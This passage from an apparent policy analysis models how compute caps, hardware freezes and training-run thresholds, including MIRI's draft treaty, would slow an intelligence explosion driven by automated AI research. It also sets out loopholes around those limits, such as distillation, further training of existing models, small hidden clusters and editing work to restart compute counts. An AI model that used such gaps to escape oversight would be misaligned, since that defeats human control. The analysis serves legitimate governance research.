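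But the gains that remain could still be extremely dangerous. Davidson and Houlden use a rough estimate by Ryan Greenblatt to illustrate a millionfold increase in effective compute, the bottom of their range. In their example, a company that started with 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts could end up with 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast as before. A regulator would have to cut a company from a million chips to one to cancel that gain through hardware alone.

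A cap could do more if it took effect before AI had automated research. Developers would then need better algorithms to reach full automation, and finding them would use up part of the available improvement. If the cap limited training runs to 10²⁶ FLOP instead of 10²⁸, the remaining room for improvement would shrink from 6–16 orders of magnitude to 4–14. Even four orders of magnitude would be a bigger jump than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and it would start from AI that could already do all of a company's research.

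## Simulations of AI progress with hardware frozen or cut

A simulation can estimate how fast AI would improve under a compute cap by combining the returns to research, the need for experiments and the distance to software's limits. Existing simulations often model different caps and compare them with different baselines, so their widely varying results may conflict less than they seem to.

### Constant compute after full automation

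Davidson and Houlden simulate a company that has just automated all its AI research and whose compute stays constant from then on. Nobody pauses the work for safety checks or legal advice. Progress depends on research labour and experiment compute, combined in a Cobb–Douglas function, and labour grows in proportion to software. Each run draws four inputs at random from these ranges:

| Input | Low | Median | High |
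|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to software's limits, in years of recent progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| p, the number of times the pace doubles when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The figure for the initial speed-up is based mostly on people's estimates. Five AI researchers estimated how much full automation would speed up overall progress. Their average answer was five times, which implies ten times for software alone if software accounts for half of progress. Other methods gave between 5 and 28 times for roughly this level of automation. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8 because weaker AI systems will probably have found many of the easy improvements already.

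Davidson and Houlden estimate r much as Eth and Davidson did, starting from 1.4 for image recognition and adjusting it upwards to about 4. In their model, freezing hardware then lowers r to 1.7, and progress made before full automation lowers it to 1.2, so the median estimate stays above 1.

Each run then repeats three steps:

1. Double software efficiency and add the current doubling time to the clock.
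2. Multiply the doubling time by 2^(p × (1/r − 1)).
3. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that r reaches zero at software's limit.

The simpler growth equation for r is equivalent to setting p to 1. At r = 2, each doubling then takes 0.71 times as long as the last. With p at 0.3, each doubling takes 0.90 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates much less.

Davidson and Houlden count software as having doubled when an improvement is as useful as doubling the number of AI researchers, and assume that this has recently happened every three months. In a run with every input at its median, an eightfold speed-up cuts that to about 11 days. The doubling time falls to about nine days after four or five months, by which point r has dropped to 1, and then lengthens. Software doubles about 35 times in the first year. This is a little over four years of overall progress, because a normal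 year brings four software doublings and an equal contribution from hardware.

Nearly all of that progress comes from the initial jump in speed. If software progress stayed eight times as fast as before, without any further acceleration, the company would still make four years of progress in the year. The dispute about whether r is above 1 matters much more in the extreme runs than in the typical one.

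The full set of runs gives these probabilities:

| Amount of progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

Davidson and Houlden trust their results to at most one significant figure, so they give headline figures of about 60% and 20%. Ten years of progress in one year usually requires a distant limit on software and returns that stay favourable until software gets close to that limit.

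They also tried two variants. In the first, the company uses part of its software gains to shorten training runs so that retraining keeps up with research, and the results hardly change. In the second, AI speeds up research gradually over five years before full automation. The chance of ten years of progress in a single year rises from 17% to 32%, but this variant also assumes higher values of r and more room for improvement.

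Davidson and Houlden call constant compute a conservative assumption because they expect companies to keep adding chips. For a regulator, constant compute would be a success, equivalent to a perfectly enforced freeze that starts on the day of full automation. Even then, at least three years of progress would probably happen within a year.

They don't simulate a cut, but its effect can be calculated from their equations. With their median inputs, the pace of software progress is proportional to total research input raised to the power 0.6. If a company loses 90% of its chips, it has a tenth as many AI researchers and a tenth of the experiment compute, so progress slows by a factor of 10^0.6, or about 4. The typical run would then proceed at roughly the pace of recent years. This estimate leaves out the compute needed to train the improved models, and that omission matters.

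### Older models and the problem with a sudden cut

Earlier models of AI takeoff, the transition from AI that can do some human work to AI that can do all of it, mostly assumed that hardware would keep growing. In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published Davidson's compute-centric framework, which estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. Davidson's best guess was that this would require 10,000 times as much effective compute. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gave about a 15% chance that the transition would take under a year and about a 60% chance that it would take under five. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) added a model of the whole economy, in which investors decide how much to spend on compute.

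According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson's framework originally forecast general human-level AI in 2040, but with newer data on compute and algorithms it forecasts the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE's median settings give 2034.

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, is based on measured trends in AI abilities instead of comparisons with the brain. It treats research effort as the number of experiments a company can run, multiplied by its research taste, meaning how well it chooses and interprets them. Labour and experiment compute are slight complements in the model, so unlimited coding labour alone raises research effort only about fifteenfold in the median case.

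Better taste could still produce an explosion on fixed hardware. With the parameters chosen by Eli Lifland, one of the model's creators, this happens in 38% of simulations. In the median simulation, if only taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take 20% longer than the last. Lifland's model is thus somewhat less favourable to an explosion than Davidson and Houlden's, in which progress initially accelerates in about 60% of runs.

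All these models originally calculated effective compute, E, in the same way:

E = C × S

C is all the training compute accumulated so far, and S is current software efficiency. This setup works tolerably well while everything grows smoothly, but badly if a company suddenly loses most of its chips.

Suppose a company's best model was trained with 100 units of effective compute. The company has been adding 100 units of training compute a year, and its software efficiency will double over the next year. A regulator now cuts its training compute to 10 units a year.

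One way to represent the cut in the formula is to divide C by ten, but this exaggerates its effect. Effective compute immediately drops from 100 to 10, as if the company had lost its best model, but the company still has that model and can use it for research.

The alternative is to keep the accumulated 100 units and add only 10. After a year C is 110 and S has doubled, so effective compute is 220. The cut appears to have very little effect only because the formula applies the new algorithms to training done before they were invented. A company has to spend compute on training to benefit from a better algorithm, and this one has only a tenth of its former supply.

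In July 2026, an analysis built on the AI Futures Model fixed this by treating training as a flow:

E′ = T × S

E′ is the rate at which effective compute increases, and T is the training compute used per year. Each operation counts in proportion to the efficiency of the software in use at the time. In the example, the company ends the year with about 114 units with the cut and 244 without it.

The AI Futures Project then made a similar change to its main forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes a model that accounts for the training needed to apply software improvements. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely, and it makes it possible to estimate the effects of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

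The flow equation still simplifies a lot. It treats all of AI development as one continuous training run, but companies sometimes have to start from scratch, for instance to use a new network design. Starting again would take far longer on a tenth of the chips, so in this respect the equation probably understates the effect of a cut.

### How much a tenfold cut slows progress

The July analysis compares two companies from the moment they reach the same level of AI. One has its compute frozen, while the other loses 90% of its research compute and then has the rest frozen. Research compute covers experiments, automated researchers and final training runs. The company cuts all three by the same proportion.

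In the median case, the company with the cut takes about six times as long as a company with frozen hardware to get from one level of capability to another, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown would be larger relative to a company that keeps adding chips.

It's possible to derive this slowdown, N, with a little algebra. Let g be the growth rate of effective compute. From the flow equation,

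g = E′ ÷ E = T × S ÷ E

If T is constant, the numerator grows at the same rate as software, s. The growth rate of g is then s − g, so g rises when it is below s and falls when it is above s. Over time, effective compute ends up growing at rate s.

A tenfold cut immediately divides g by ten, and then g partly recovers. Suppose software efficiency and effective compute are both growing tenfold a year, and the cut reduces software growth to 2.5-fold a year. Effective compute at first grows by only 26% a year. If software growth held steady, the growth rate of effective compute would take almost three years to reach four fifths of software's. A fast takeoff would shorten this delay, because g catches up sooner when s is high.

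The rest of the derivation concerns how far s falls. Software grows at a rate that depends on research effort, R, and on the difficulty of finding further improvements, which rises as S^β:

s = R ÷ S^β

If β is 1, twice as much research effort is needed to sustain the same growth rate once software has become twice as efficient. Now compare the two companies at the same level of effective compute. The cut has divided compute by k and research effort by f, so

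N = s(full) ÷ s(cut) = f × [S(cut) ÷ S(full)]^β

The company with fewer chips needs better software to reach the same capability, so it has already used up more of the easy ideas. Once g has caught up with s, the flow equation gives S = s × E ÷ T. At equal E, the company with the cut has a T that is k times smaller and an s that is N times smaller, so its software must be k ÷ N times as efficient as the other company's. Substituting this gives

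N = f × (k ÷ N)^β

and therefore

N = k^(β/(1+β)) × f^(1/(1+β))

The formula gives sensible results at the extremes. If β is 0, ideas never get harder to find and N equals f, the loss of research effort. If β is very large, software can hardly improve, so the company can't make up for its missing chips and N approaches k.

For a tenfold cut, k is 10. Interviews and surveys of AI researchers give an f of about 2.5, which matches Greenblatt's estimate. If β is 1, N is the square root of 25 (10 × 2.5), or 5. At any given level of capability, the company with the cut has software twice as efficient as the other company's. Its research effort is 2.5 times lower and each improvement is twice as hard to find, which again gives a fivefold slowdown.

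The next table extends the calculation to other cuts, assuming that every tenfold cut reduces research effort 2.5 times.

| Cut in research compute | β = 0 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| 99% | 6.3 | 16 | 25 | 40 | 63 |

Halving a company's research compute therefore slows it by less than a factor of two in every case. The bottom row is the least reliable, because nobody knows much about how researchers would cope with a hundredth as many experiments.

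With f at 2.5, the median slowdown of 6 corresponds to a β of about 1.7, and the ends of the 80% interval correspond to roughly 0.3 and 5. In the simulations, most of the uncertainty about N comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today, though the estimate of f also matters. The slowdown varies little with the level of AI at which the cut happens, staying between 5.2 and about 6 with median parameters. It's about 5 if the cut comes two years before AI can take over all of a company's coding.

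Cutting hardware helps least in the most dangerous cases. A low β means that ideas stay easy to find, which makes a software intelligence explosion more likely and also makes N smaller. In the AI Futures Model, better research taste alone can sustain acceleration if each doubling of effective compute doubles taste more than β times. So in the most dangerous simulations, losing 90% of the chips tends to slow an explosion by a factor of three or four instead of six or seven.

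Assuming that the company keeps dividing its compute in the same proportions probably overstates how effective the cut would be. A sensible company would protect its most valuable use of compute, perhaps by running fewer copies of its AI researchers so that it could do more experiments. Automated researchers might also learn to cope with scarcity better than the survey respondents expected.

### A model in which progress follows compute

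*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reaches a much more optimistic conclusion about limits on hardware. The paper measures progress by METR's time horizon, the length of software tasks, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with 50% reliability. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that algorithmic efficiency improves only through experiment compute. Call algorithmic efficiency A and experiment compute X. Then

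growth rate of A ∝ X^λ ÷ A^β

As before, β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, while λ describes how strongly progress responds to more experiments. If experiment compute grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of X. Both time horizons and total research compute have grown exponentially, and Whitfill and colleagues infer that one is proportional to the other:

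growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of compute

If compute grew half as fast, time horizons would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

The researchers tested the model's prediction that, among AI models with the same algorithms, the time horizon rises by a constant percentage for each 1% increase in training compute. They compared models of different sizes in Meta's Llama 3.1 family and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, mostly using time horizons inferred from other benchmarks. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation within each model family and benchmark, or 95% after a correction for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and data. At this slope, ten times the training compute gives a time horizon nearly three times as long. This supports the assumed link between training compute and time horizons, but it doesn't test the more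 contentious assumption that labour makes no difference to algorithmic progress.

Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's own projections of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In their model, this slowdown pushes back AI that can do month-long tasks with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and AI that can do them with 80% reliability by seven years. If the benefits of compute diminish at larger scales, as their data weakly suggest, the delays are longer. For week-long tasks at 50% reliability, the delay increases from two years to seven.

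Their main equation covers a steady slowdown. Applied to a complete freeze, it implies that progress slows gradually and eventually stops. If β is 1 and algorithms were improving 3.5-fold a year before the freeze, the annual rate would fall to about 1.7-fold after one year and 1.3-fold after three.

The model doesn't account for AI doing the research. Whitfill and colleagues state that it rules out a software-only explosion and is accurate only until one begins. In a version where human researchers contribute to algorithmic progress, halving the growth of compute reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But that labour force grows through hiring, by a factor of 1.6 a year, and doesn't expand when software improves.

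One can add the missing feedback by making research labour double whenever software does. With the cited values, λ/β is about 0.95 for OpenAI. On fixed hardware, r is that figure multiplied by the weight of labour in research, which is less than 1, so r must be below 0.95. Progress would still fade after a freeze, but more slowly than without the feedback. The optimistic conclusion therefore depends both on leaving AI researchers out and on an estimate of λ/β low enough to prevent an explosion, and other estimates are higher.

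Recent evidence casts some doubt on strict proportionality. If AI labour caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, as METR tentatively thinks, compute is no longer the only input that matters. Whitfill and colleagues' model may therefore be a poor guide to 2027, even if it described the years up to 2025 well.

### Where the disagreement comes from

Most of the difference in results comes from how the models treat the feedback between better software and more research. In Davidson and Houlden's model, research labour rises as software improves, so progress can sustain itself on the same chips. Whitfill and colleagues' model has no such feedback, so progress depends on continued growth in compute. The AI Futures Model includes feedback through both coding and research taste, but limits how much coding labour can achieve without more experiments.

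Davidson and Houlden use a Cobb–Douglas function, which sets no ceiling on the pace of software progress. This choice matters mainly for their fastest runs, some of which begin at close to 32 times the recent pace. In the run with median inputs, progress peaks at about 11 times the recent pace, well below the ceiling of about 30 times in Forethought's example with ρ at −0.2. A ceiling would remove much of the 18% chance of ten years' progress in one year, but less of the 57% chance of three years' progress.

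None of these models includes Trammell's limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. Davidson and Houlden include diminishing returns, since p is below 1, but in their model each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage, however many there already are. If Trammell is right, his limit would again slow the fastest runs most.

The models agree more closely on the effect of a compute cut than on how fast AI would progress without one. Putting Davidson and Houlden's median values into the formula for N gives a roughly fivefold slowdown for a tenfold cut, close to the AI Futures Model's sixfold. In the median run of Davidson and Houlden's simulation, a sixfold slowdown would spread just over four years of progress across six years, which is slower than the recent pace. But 12% of their runs fit at least ten years of progress into four months.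 A sixfold slowdown would stretch those four months to only two years, and N is probably lower in those runs.

### A freeze and a tenfold cut

A freeze stops compute from growing, while a cut reduces the amount available. When a freeze begins, the company can still run as many AI researchers and experiments as before, and it loses only the chips it would have added later. The effect therefore builds up slowly and is largest if the freeze begins long before AI automates research.

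In earlier runs of the AI Futures Model, the effect of a compute freeze depends heavily on when it starts. With the parameters of Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on the model with Lifland, AI fully automates a company's coding in 2030 without a freeze and becomes superintelligent 16 months later. If experiment and training compute stop growing at the start of 2027, coding automation is delayed until 2039, and superintelligence takes well over five more years. If the freeze starts in 2029, coding automation arrives in March 2031, only about a year late, but superintelligence still takes about four more years.

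The timing of a freeze matters because compute growth drives much of the progress before AI takes over the research. In a simplified version of the calculation, about 70% of the growth in research effort comes from additional experiment compute and the rest from hiring. A company whose compute is frozen early has to find most of the algorithmic improvements it still needs while its research effort hardly grows. If the freeze comes two years later, the company has far more chips and better software, and needs few further improvements.

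By November 2026, forecast timelines had become much shorter. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. If they are right, a freeze at the start of 2027 would probably resemble the late freeze in the earlier runs, in that it would hardly delay automated research but might still slow later progress.

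A cut works immediately whenever it is imposed, so it is a stronger policy than a freeze once automation is close, but it also demands much more. With hardware quadrupling every year, a company that loses 90% of its research compute goes back to what it had about 20 months earlier. Someone would have to switch off the excess chips or move them to other work, such as serving customers.

A cut also achieves much less if compute then starts growing again. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a company that loses 90% of its compute and then resumes quadrupling it every year eventually returns to its old rate of progress, about 20 months behind schedule. The sixfold slowdown in the AI Futures Model lasts because the company's compute stays at the lower level.

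## Limits on single training runs and on total computing power

The simulations cut or freeze all the compute a company uses for research. Most legal thresholds and treaty proposals apply only to the number of operations used to train one model. Under such a per-run threshold, a company may own any number of chips and start any number of training runs, as long as no run exceeds the threshold. An aggregate cap instead covers all of an actor's hardware or operations.

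Existing laws use compute thresholds to decide who has extra duties, but don't forbid exceeding them. The EU's AI Act requires risk assessments and incident reports from developers who train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, also required reports on computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU's threshold is fixed, while the compute behind frontier models has doubled about every six months.

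As developers spend more on training, more models pass any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, which is a reason to raise the threshold if regulators want to concentrate on a few leading models. But better algorithms also let developers build more capable models below the threshold, which is a reason to lower it.

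### The main proposals

*Taking control*, a 2023 policy paper, set out a two-tier design. Above a "moratorium threshold", only one international laboratory could train models. Above a lower "danger threshold", developers would need a regulator's oversight. The paper left the numbers to later proposals, and those numbers differ a great deal.

The strictest proposal is a draft treaty, to be led by the United States and China, written by staff at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would ban runs above 10²⁷ FLOP, as would *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay that argues for preventing artificial general intelligence altogether. All three also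 set a threshold for computing speed. The table uses the comparison in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) and adds how long the largest legal training run would take at each threshold speed.

| Proposal | Ban on training runs | Limit on speed | Oversight begins at | Time for the largest legal run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | none inside monitored facilities | 10²² FLOP, or more than 16 H100s | 2 years on 16 H100s |
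| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per second | 3.2 years |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second | 10²⁵ FLOP, or 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 116 days |

The last column divides the number of operations by the computing speed. At 10²⁰ FLOP per second, 10²⁷ operations take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. This assumes the chips run at full speed. At a more realistic 30%, the same run would take over a year. The MIRI figure already allows for idle time.

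Aguirre's limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s, applies to the speed at which one AI system produces its outputs. On Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025, the company could have run about 17 separate systems at the limit. Applying the same limit to the company's total would have taken away about 94% of its chips. Only a cap on total hardware would reduce the number of systems.

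### How fast a training limit erodes

Scher and colleagues cite the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to conduct underground nuclear tests above 150 kilotons. A 150-kiloton explosion has the same force every year, but the best model that a developer can train with 10²⁴ FLOP keeps getting better.

Suppose that some dangerous capability currently needs G times the permitted compute, and that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *a* each year. The capability then fits under the limit after

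years = log G ÷ log *a*

| Growth in efficiency | Needs 10 times the limit | Needs 100 times | Needs 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10 times a year | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years |
| 60 times a year | 7 months | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |
| 3 times a month | 2.1 months | 4.2 months | 6.3 months |

The first row uses the historical estimate that MIRI relies on, and the third uses the highest estimate cited in *The Closing Window*. The last row is the hypothetical case in which automated researchers triple efficiency every month.

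Making the limit ten times stricter moves a capability one column to the right. The thousandfold difference between MIRI's ban and Aguirre's therefore adds a delay of 6.3 years in the first row and about six months in the last. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first AI able to automate all AI research will need 10²⁸ FLOP. If efficiency triples every year, such a system would become legal after 2.1 years under a limit of 10²⁷ and after 8.4 years under a limit of 10²⁴.

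Aguirre cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. Aguirre accepts that a compute limit wouldn't stay useful for long if the most capable systems followed the same trend, and would let an international agency lower the limit to compensate.

The formula treats *a* as independent of the limit, which is probably too pessimistic. If much of the measured gain in efficiency appears only in large training runs, a ban on large runs removes some of it. By Forethought's figures for 2017 to 2025, efficiency grew 3.5-fold a year with the historical growth in compute, but would have grown only 1.9-fold a year if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. At the slower rate, a hundredfold gap would last 7.3 years instead of 3.7. All the proposed limits are far higher than 10¹⁸ FLOP, so the real benefit would be smaller.

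Scher and colleagues worry more about sudden jumps in algorithmic efficiency than about steady erosion of the limit, which would at least give regulators some warning. They cite an estimate that the switch to the Transformer cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the usual rate. A similar discovery under a treaty could allow a dangerous model to be trained within the limit before anyone had revised the limit.

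### What a count of training operations leaves out

Even if algorithms stood still, the operations in a training run would be an incomplete measure of what a company can do.

Experiments are the largest category of computing that a per-run limit leaves out. At 30% of peak speed, OpenAI's estimated hardware could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about half an hour, or about 45 such runs a day, each within MIRI's strictest limit. Together, the published experiments behind the 36 innovations that Barnett catalogued used only one and a half times that limit, so at most one model trained in them could have exceeded it. If the per-run limit had been the only rule, researchers could have made practically all of these discoveries legally.

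A developer can also keep training a model that already exists. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had released many of them for anyone to download. A law that counted only new training would let a company start from one of these models and train it much further. Aguirre would add the operations used for further training to those used for the original model. MIRI's draft sets a separate, lower limit for further training.

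Distillation also lets a small model gain abilities that took far more compute to produce. At the 3% ratio in Epoch AI's example, a student model within MIRI's limit could come close to a teacher trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. MIRI's draft defines a training run as a process that adjusts a model's parameters, so the compute an older model uses to write training data seems not to count toward the limit. However, the draft also covers data generation by allowing developers doing monitored runs to use only approved techniques.

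A count of training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model. With the same parameters, a model can do harder tasks if it generates more reasoning before answering, or if it makes many attempts and the best one is selected. MIRI's draft leaves prompting and similar methods out of its list of restricted techniques.

Aguirre gives the most thorough answer to this. His limit of 10²⁷ FLOP applies to every computation that could have changed a given output, including training the model and any teacher model, preparing the data and producing the output itself. If one AI system's output was used to build another, the computation behind that output counts toward the second system's total. The count stops only where a person has significantly changed the input.

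Trials that people look at and discard don't count towards the limit, so nearly all experiments led by human researchers would be exempt. But the exemption refers only to human judgement. If an automated researcher ran a thousand trials and chose the best, then on a literal reading all of them would count because they influenced the result, and so would the compute used to run the researcher. A fully automated research programme on OpenAI's hardware would then use up its allowance in about 22 days. On this reading, the per-run threshold would act much more like a cap on the feedback loop.

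It would also be very hard to administer. Someone would have to trace the ancestry of every dataset and every line of code, and a company could try to restart the count by having an employee edit the work at each stage. According to Ansari, no jurisdiction can independently verify even the ordinary training figures that developers report. Chips that securely count their own operations would take an estimated 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to come into wide use.

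### The thresholds in MIRI's draft

MIRI published its draft in November 2025. It has four numbers, and its authors call them best guesses that negotiators should revise.

The ban on training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP is deliberately set below the compute used to train some models already in use. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and both were near the frontier in 2025. A run at the limit would have cost around a million dollars. A reader commenting on MIRI's explanation of the thresholds noted that the EU's threshold is ten times as high and California's SB 53 threshold is a hundred times as high. The draft cites as a precedent the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the great naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships they already owned.

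MIRI would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until after training it. Scaling laws don't solve this, because they predict how well a model will guess the next piece of text, which is hard to translate into an ability such as doing AI research. They also assume that algorithms and data stay the same. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligent system would need, and MIRI takes this as a reason to stop well short of any amount that might be enough.

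The low limit also allows for delay, since MIRI imagined that an agreement would take effect one to two years later. If efficiency triples every year, 10²⁴ FLOP would by then be equivalent to between 3 × 10²⁴ and 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the original efficiency. If it grows sixtyfold a year, the equivalent would be between 6 × 10²⁵ and 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the strictest proposal would have become about as permissive as Aguirre's was at the start.

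The draft bans further training runs above 10²³ FLOP on models that existed before the agreement. Governments can't recall models people have already downloaded, but they can try to prevent large modifications. The limit applies to each run, and the draft has no rule for adding up several runs on the same model, although inspectors could refuse to approve a second run.

Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, anyone planning a training run above 10²² FLOP would need approval. Developers would have to hand over the code and give inspectors access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree, and the run could use only techniques on an approved list. Scher and colleagues chose that threshold because models of that size had so far seemed harmless and because hobbyists wouldn't reach it by accident. The monitoring would also let the authorities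 see how far algorithms had improved despite the treaty's restrictions on research.

Finally, any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A group that size can reach 10²² FLOP in about a week but needs two years to reach 10²⁴. To make it harder to train one model across many small clusters, the definition of a group also covers chips in separate places if fast connections link them, and it limits their combined memory.

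The last threshold, 16 chips, is the hardest to enforce. Scher and colleagues expect that data centres with 10,000 chips would be fairly easy to find, while those with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten reach a similar conclusion from the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s has large chillers that stand out in satellite images, but 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container with nothing unusual on the outside. MIRI admits that clusters of 16 probably can't be monitored reliably.

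MIRI also describes the scheme as a gamble that 10²⁴ FLOP isn't enough for superintelligence with the algorithms available when the treaty begins. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ operations by the age of 30. On that estimate, if software ever became as efficient as human learning, a developer could train a human-level expert without breaking the limit. One commenter on MIRI's explanation thought that even 10²⁰ FLOP might be enough for superintelligence. A single H100 at full speed can perform that many operations in a little over a day, so the commenter considered such a low limit very impractical to enforce and wanted a plan that didn't depend on it.

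### What an aggregate cap covers, and what it costs

A cap on all of a company's compute covers experiments, further training, distillation, long chains of reasoning and the automated researchers themselves, because they all use the same chips. It therefore doesn't depend on how a training run is defined.

Barnett describes two versions of a limit on total computing power. The first gives each actor a budget of operations that renews at regular intervals, such as 10²¹ FLOP a month. A single H100 running at 30% of its peak speed would take between five and six weeks to use that up. The second limits the combined speed of the hardware an actor may own. A limit of 5,000 trillion operations per second would allow five H100s or 16 of the older A100s. The budget is more flexible because researchers could use hundreds of chips for an hour, which some work on splitting models across chips requires.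 The hardware limit is easier to check because inspectors only need to know which chips a company has.

That check looks feasible at the scale of today's leading companies. A company would struggle to hide 100,000 chips, and enforcing a cap of a few hundred thousand per company wouldn't require finding every small cluster in the country. But a cap on each company doesn't limit the number of companies. To prevent total compute from growing, governments would also have to restrict chip production, which MIRI's draft allows its governing council to do.

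The drawback of an aggregate cap is that it affects every use of the chips, including serving customers and running medical or scientific models, and it may affect these uses first. By Denain and Wu's estimates, serving users took about two sevenths of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024. If a cap had removed that share of its chips, the company could in theory have kept all of its research by no longer serving users. A company would be very unlikely to give up all its income this way, but one that expects to automate AI research soon might accept losing some. A moderate cap could therefore harm ordinary users a lot while doing little to slow the feedback loop.

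Scher and colleagues try to avoid this drawback. Their limit of 16 H100s applies only to chips outside monitored facilities. Inside those facilities, companies could keep running existing models on as many chips as they liked, and inspectors would mainly have to distinguish training from inference. With 2025 algorithms, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow network cables would largely prevent training while still allowing inference.

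That solution works only while the permitted models can't do much AI research. The draft acknowledges that if a model can substantially automate AI development, governments must control inference as well as training. Its authors judged in August 2025 that existing models didn't obviously have this ability. METR has since found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, with AI as the likely main cause, so the same judgement would be much harder to defend now. Slow cables would not stop a million copies of a permitted model from looking for better algorithms, which is one reason the draft also bans most research on such algorithms.

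### Which limit reaches the feedback loop

A cap on total compute reduces C, the compute that runs the AI researchers in the growth equation, and so slows every later improvement. A limit on single training runs doesn't reduce C. It might even increase C, since a company that can't do a giant final run can use those chips for research. The increase would be slight because final runs use only a small share of R&D compute.

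A per-run threshold still somewhat affects the loop. The equation holds researchers' ability constant, but larger training runs produce more capable models, which presumably do better research. Some discoveries that depend on scale may also need runs that the threshold forbids. Both effects are strongest before automated researchers exist. If training the first automated researcher requires 10²⁸ FLOP, a limit of 10²⁷ or 10²⁴ keeps it illegal until software has improved enough to train it within the limit, and human researchers have to make most of those improvements. If a company has already trained an automated researcher, the threshold allows the company to run it on every chip it owns.

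A limit on single training runs mainly restricts what the feedback loop produces, while a cap on total computing power restricts the loop itself. If a capability needs 100 times the permitted training compute, and automated researchers triple efficiency every month, a company can legally develop it after 4.2 months. If governments make the training limit another 100 times stricter, this takes 8.4 months. If they instead remove 90% of the company's research compute, software progress slows by a factor of between 2.5 and 4, according to the estimates behind the simulations, and the original 4.2 months become 10 to 17.

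## Limits on the compute that runs automated researchers

A company's inference compute determines how many automated researchers it can run. A cap on inference would therefore restrict that number directly, unlike a limit on training runs.

### From operations to researchers

The number of copies of a model that can work at the same time is

copies = FLOP per second ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second per copy)

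Suppose a company uses 10²⁰ FLOP per second for inference, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at full speed. Each copy of its model uses 10¹² FLOP per token and runs at 50 tokens per second, which takes 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. The company can therefore run at most 2 million copies. If better software cuts the compute per token tenfold, the same chips can run 20 million.

Real chips would run far fewer copies. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* assumes that inference achieves 5% to 30% of peak performance, which would leave 100,000 to 600,000 copies in our example. A cap limits the number of copies multiplied by their speed, so the company could also run fewer copies faster, such as 200,000 at 500 tokens per second instead of 2 million at 50.

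The number of copies differs from the number of human researchers whose work they could do. At full speed, the 2 million copies would produce about 8.6 × 10¹² tokens a day. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that OpenAI alone can generate about 10¹³ a day. They divide that total by 500,000, the average number of tokens models used per attempt on research tasks with a limit of up to eight hours, and get a workforce equivalent to 20 million researchers, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. They assume that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's models.

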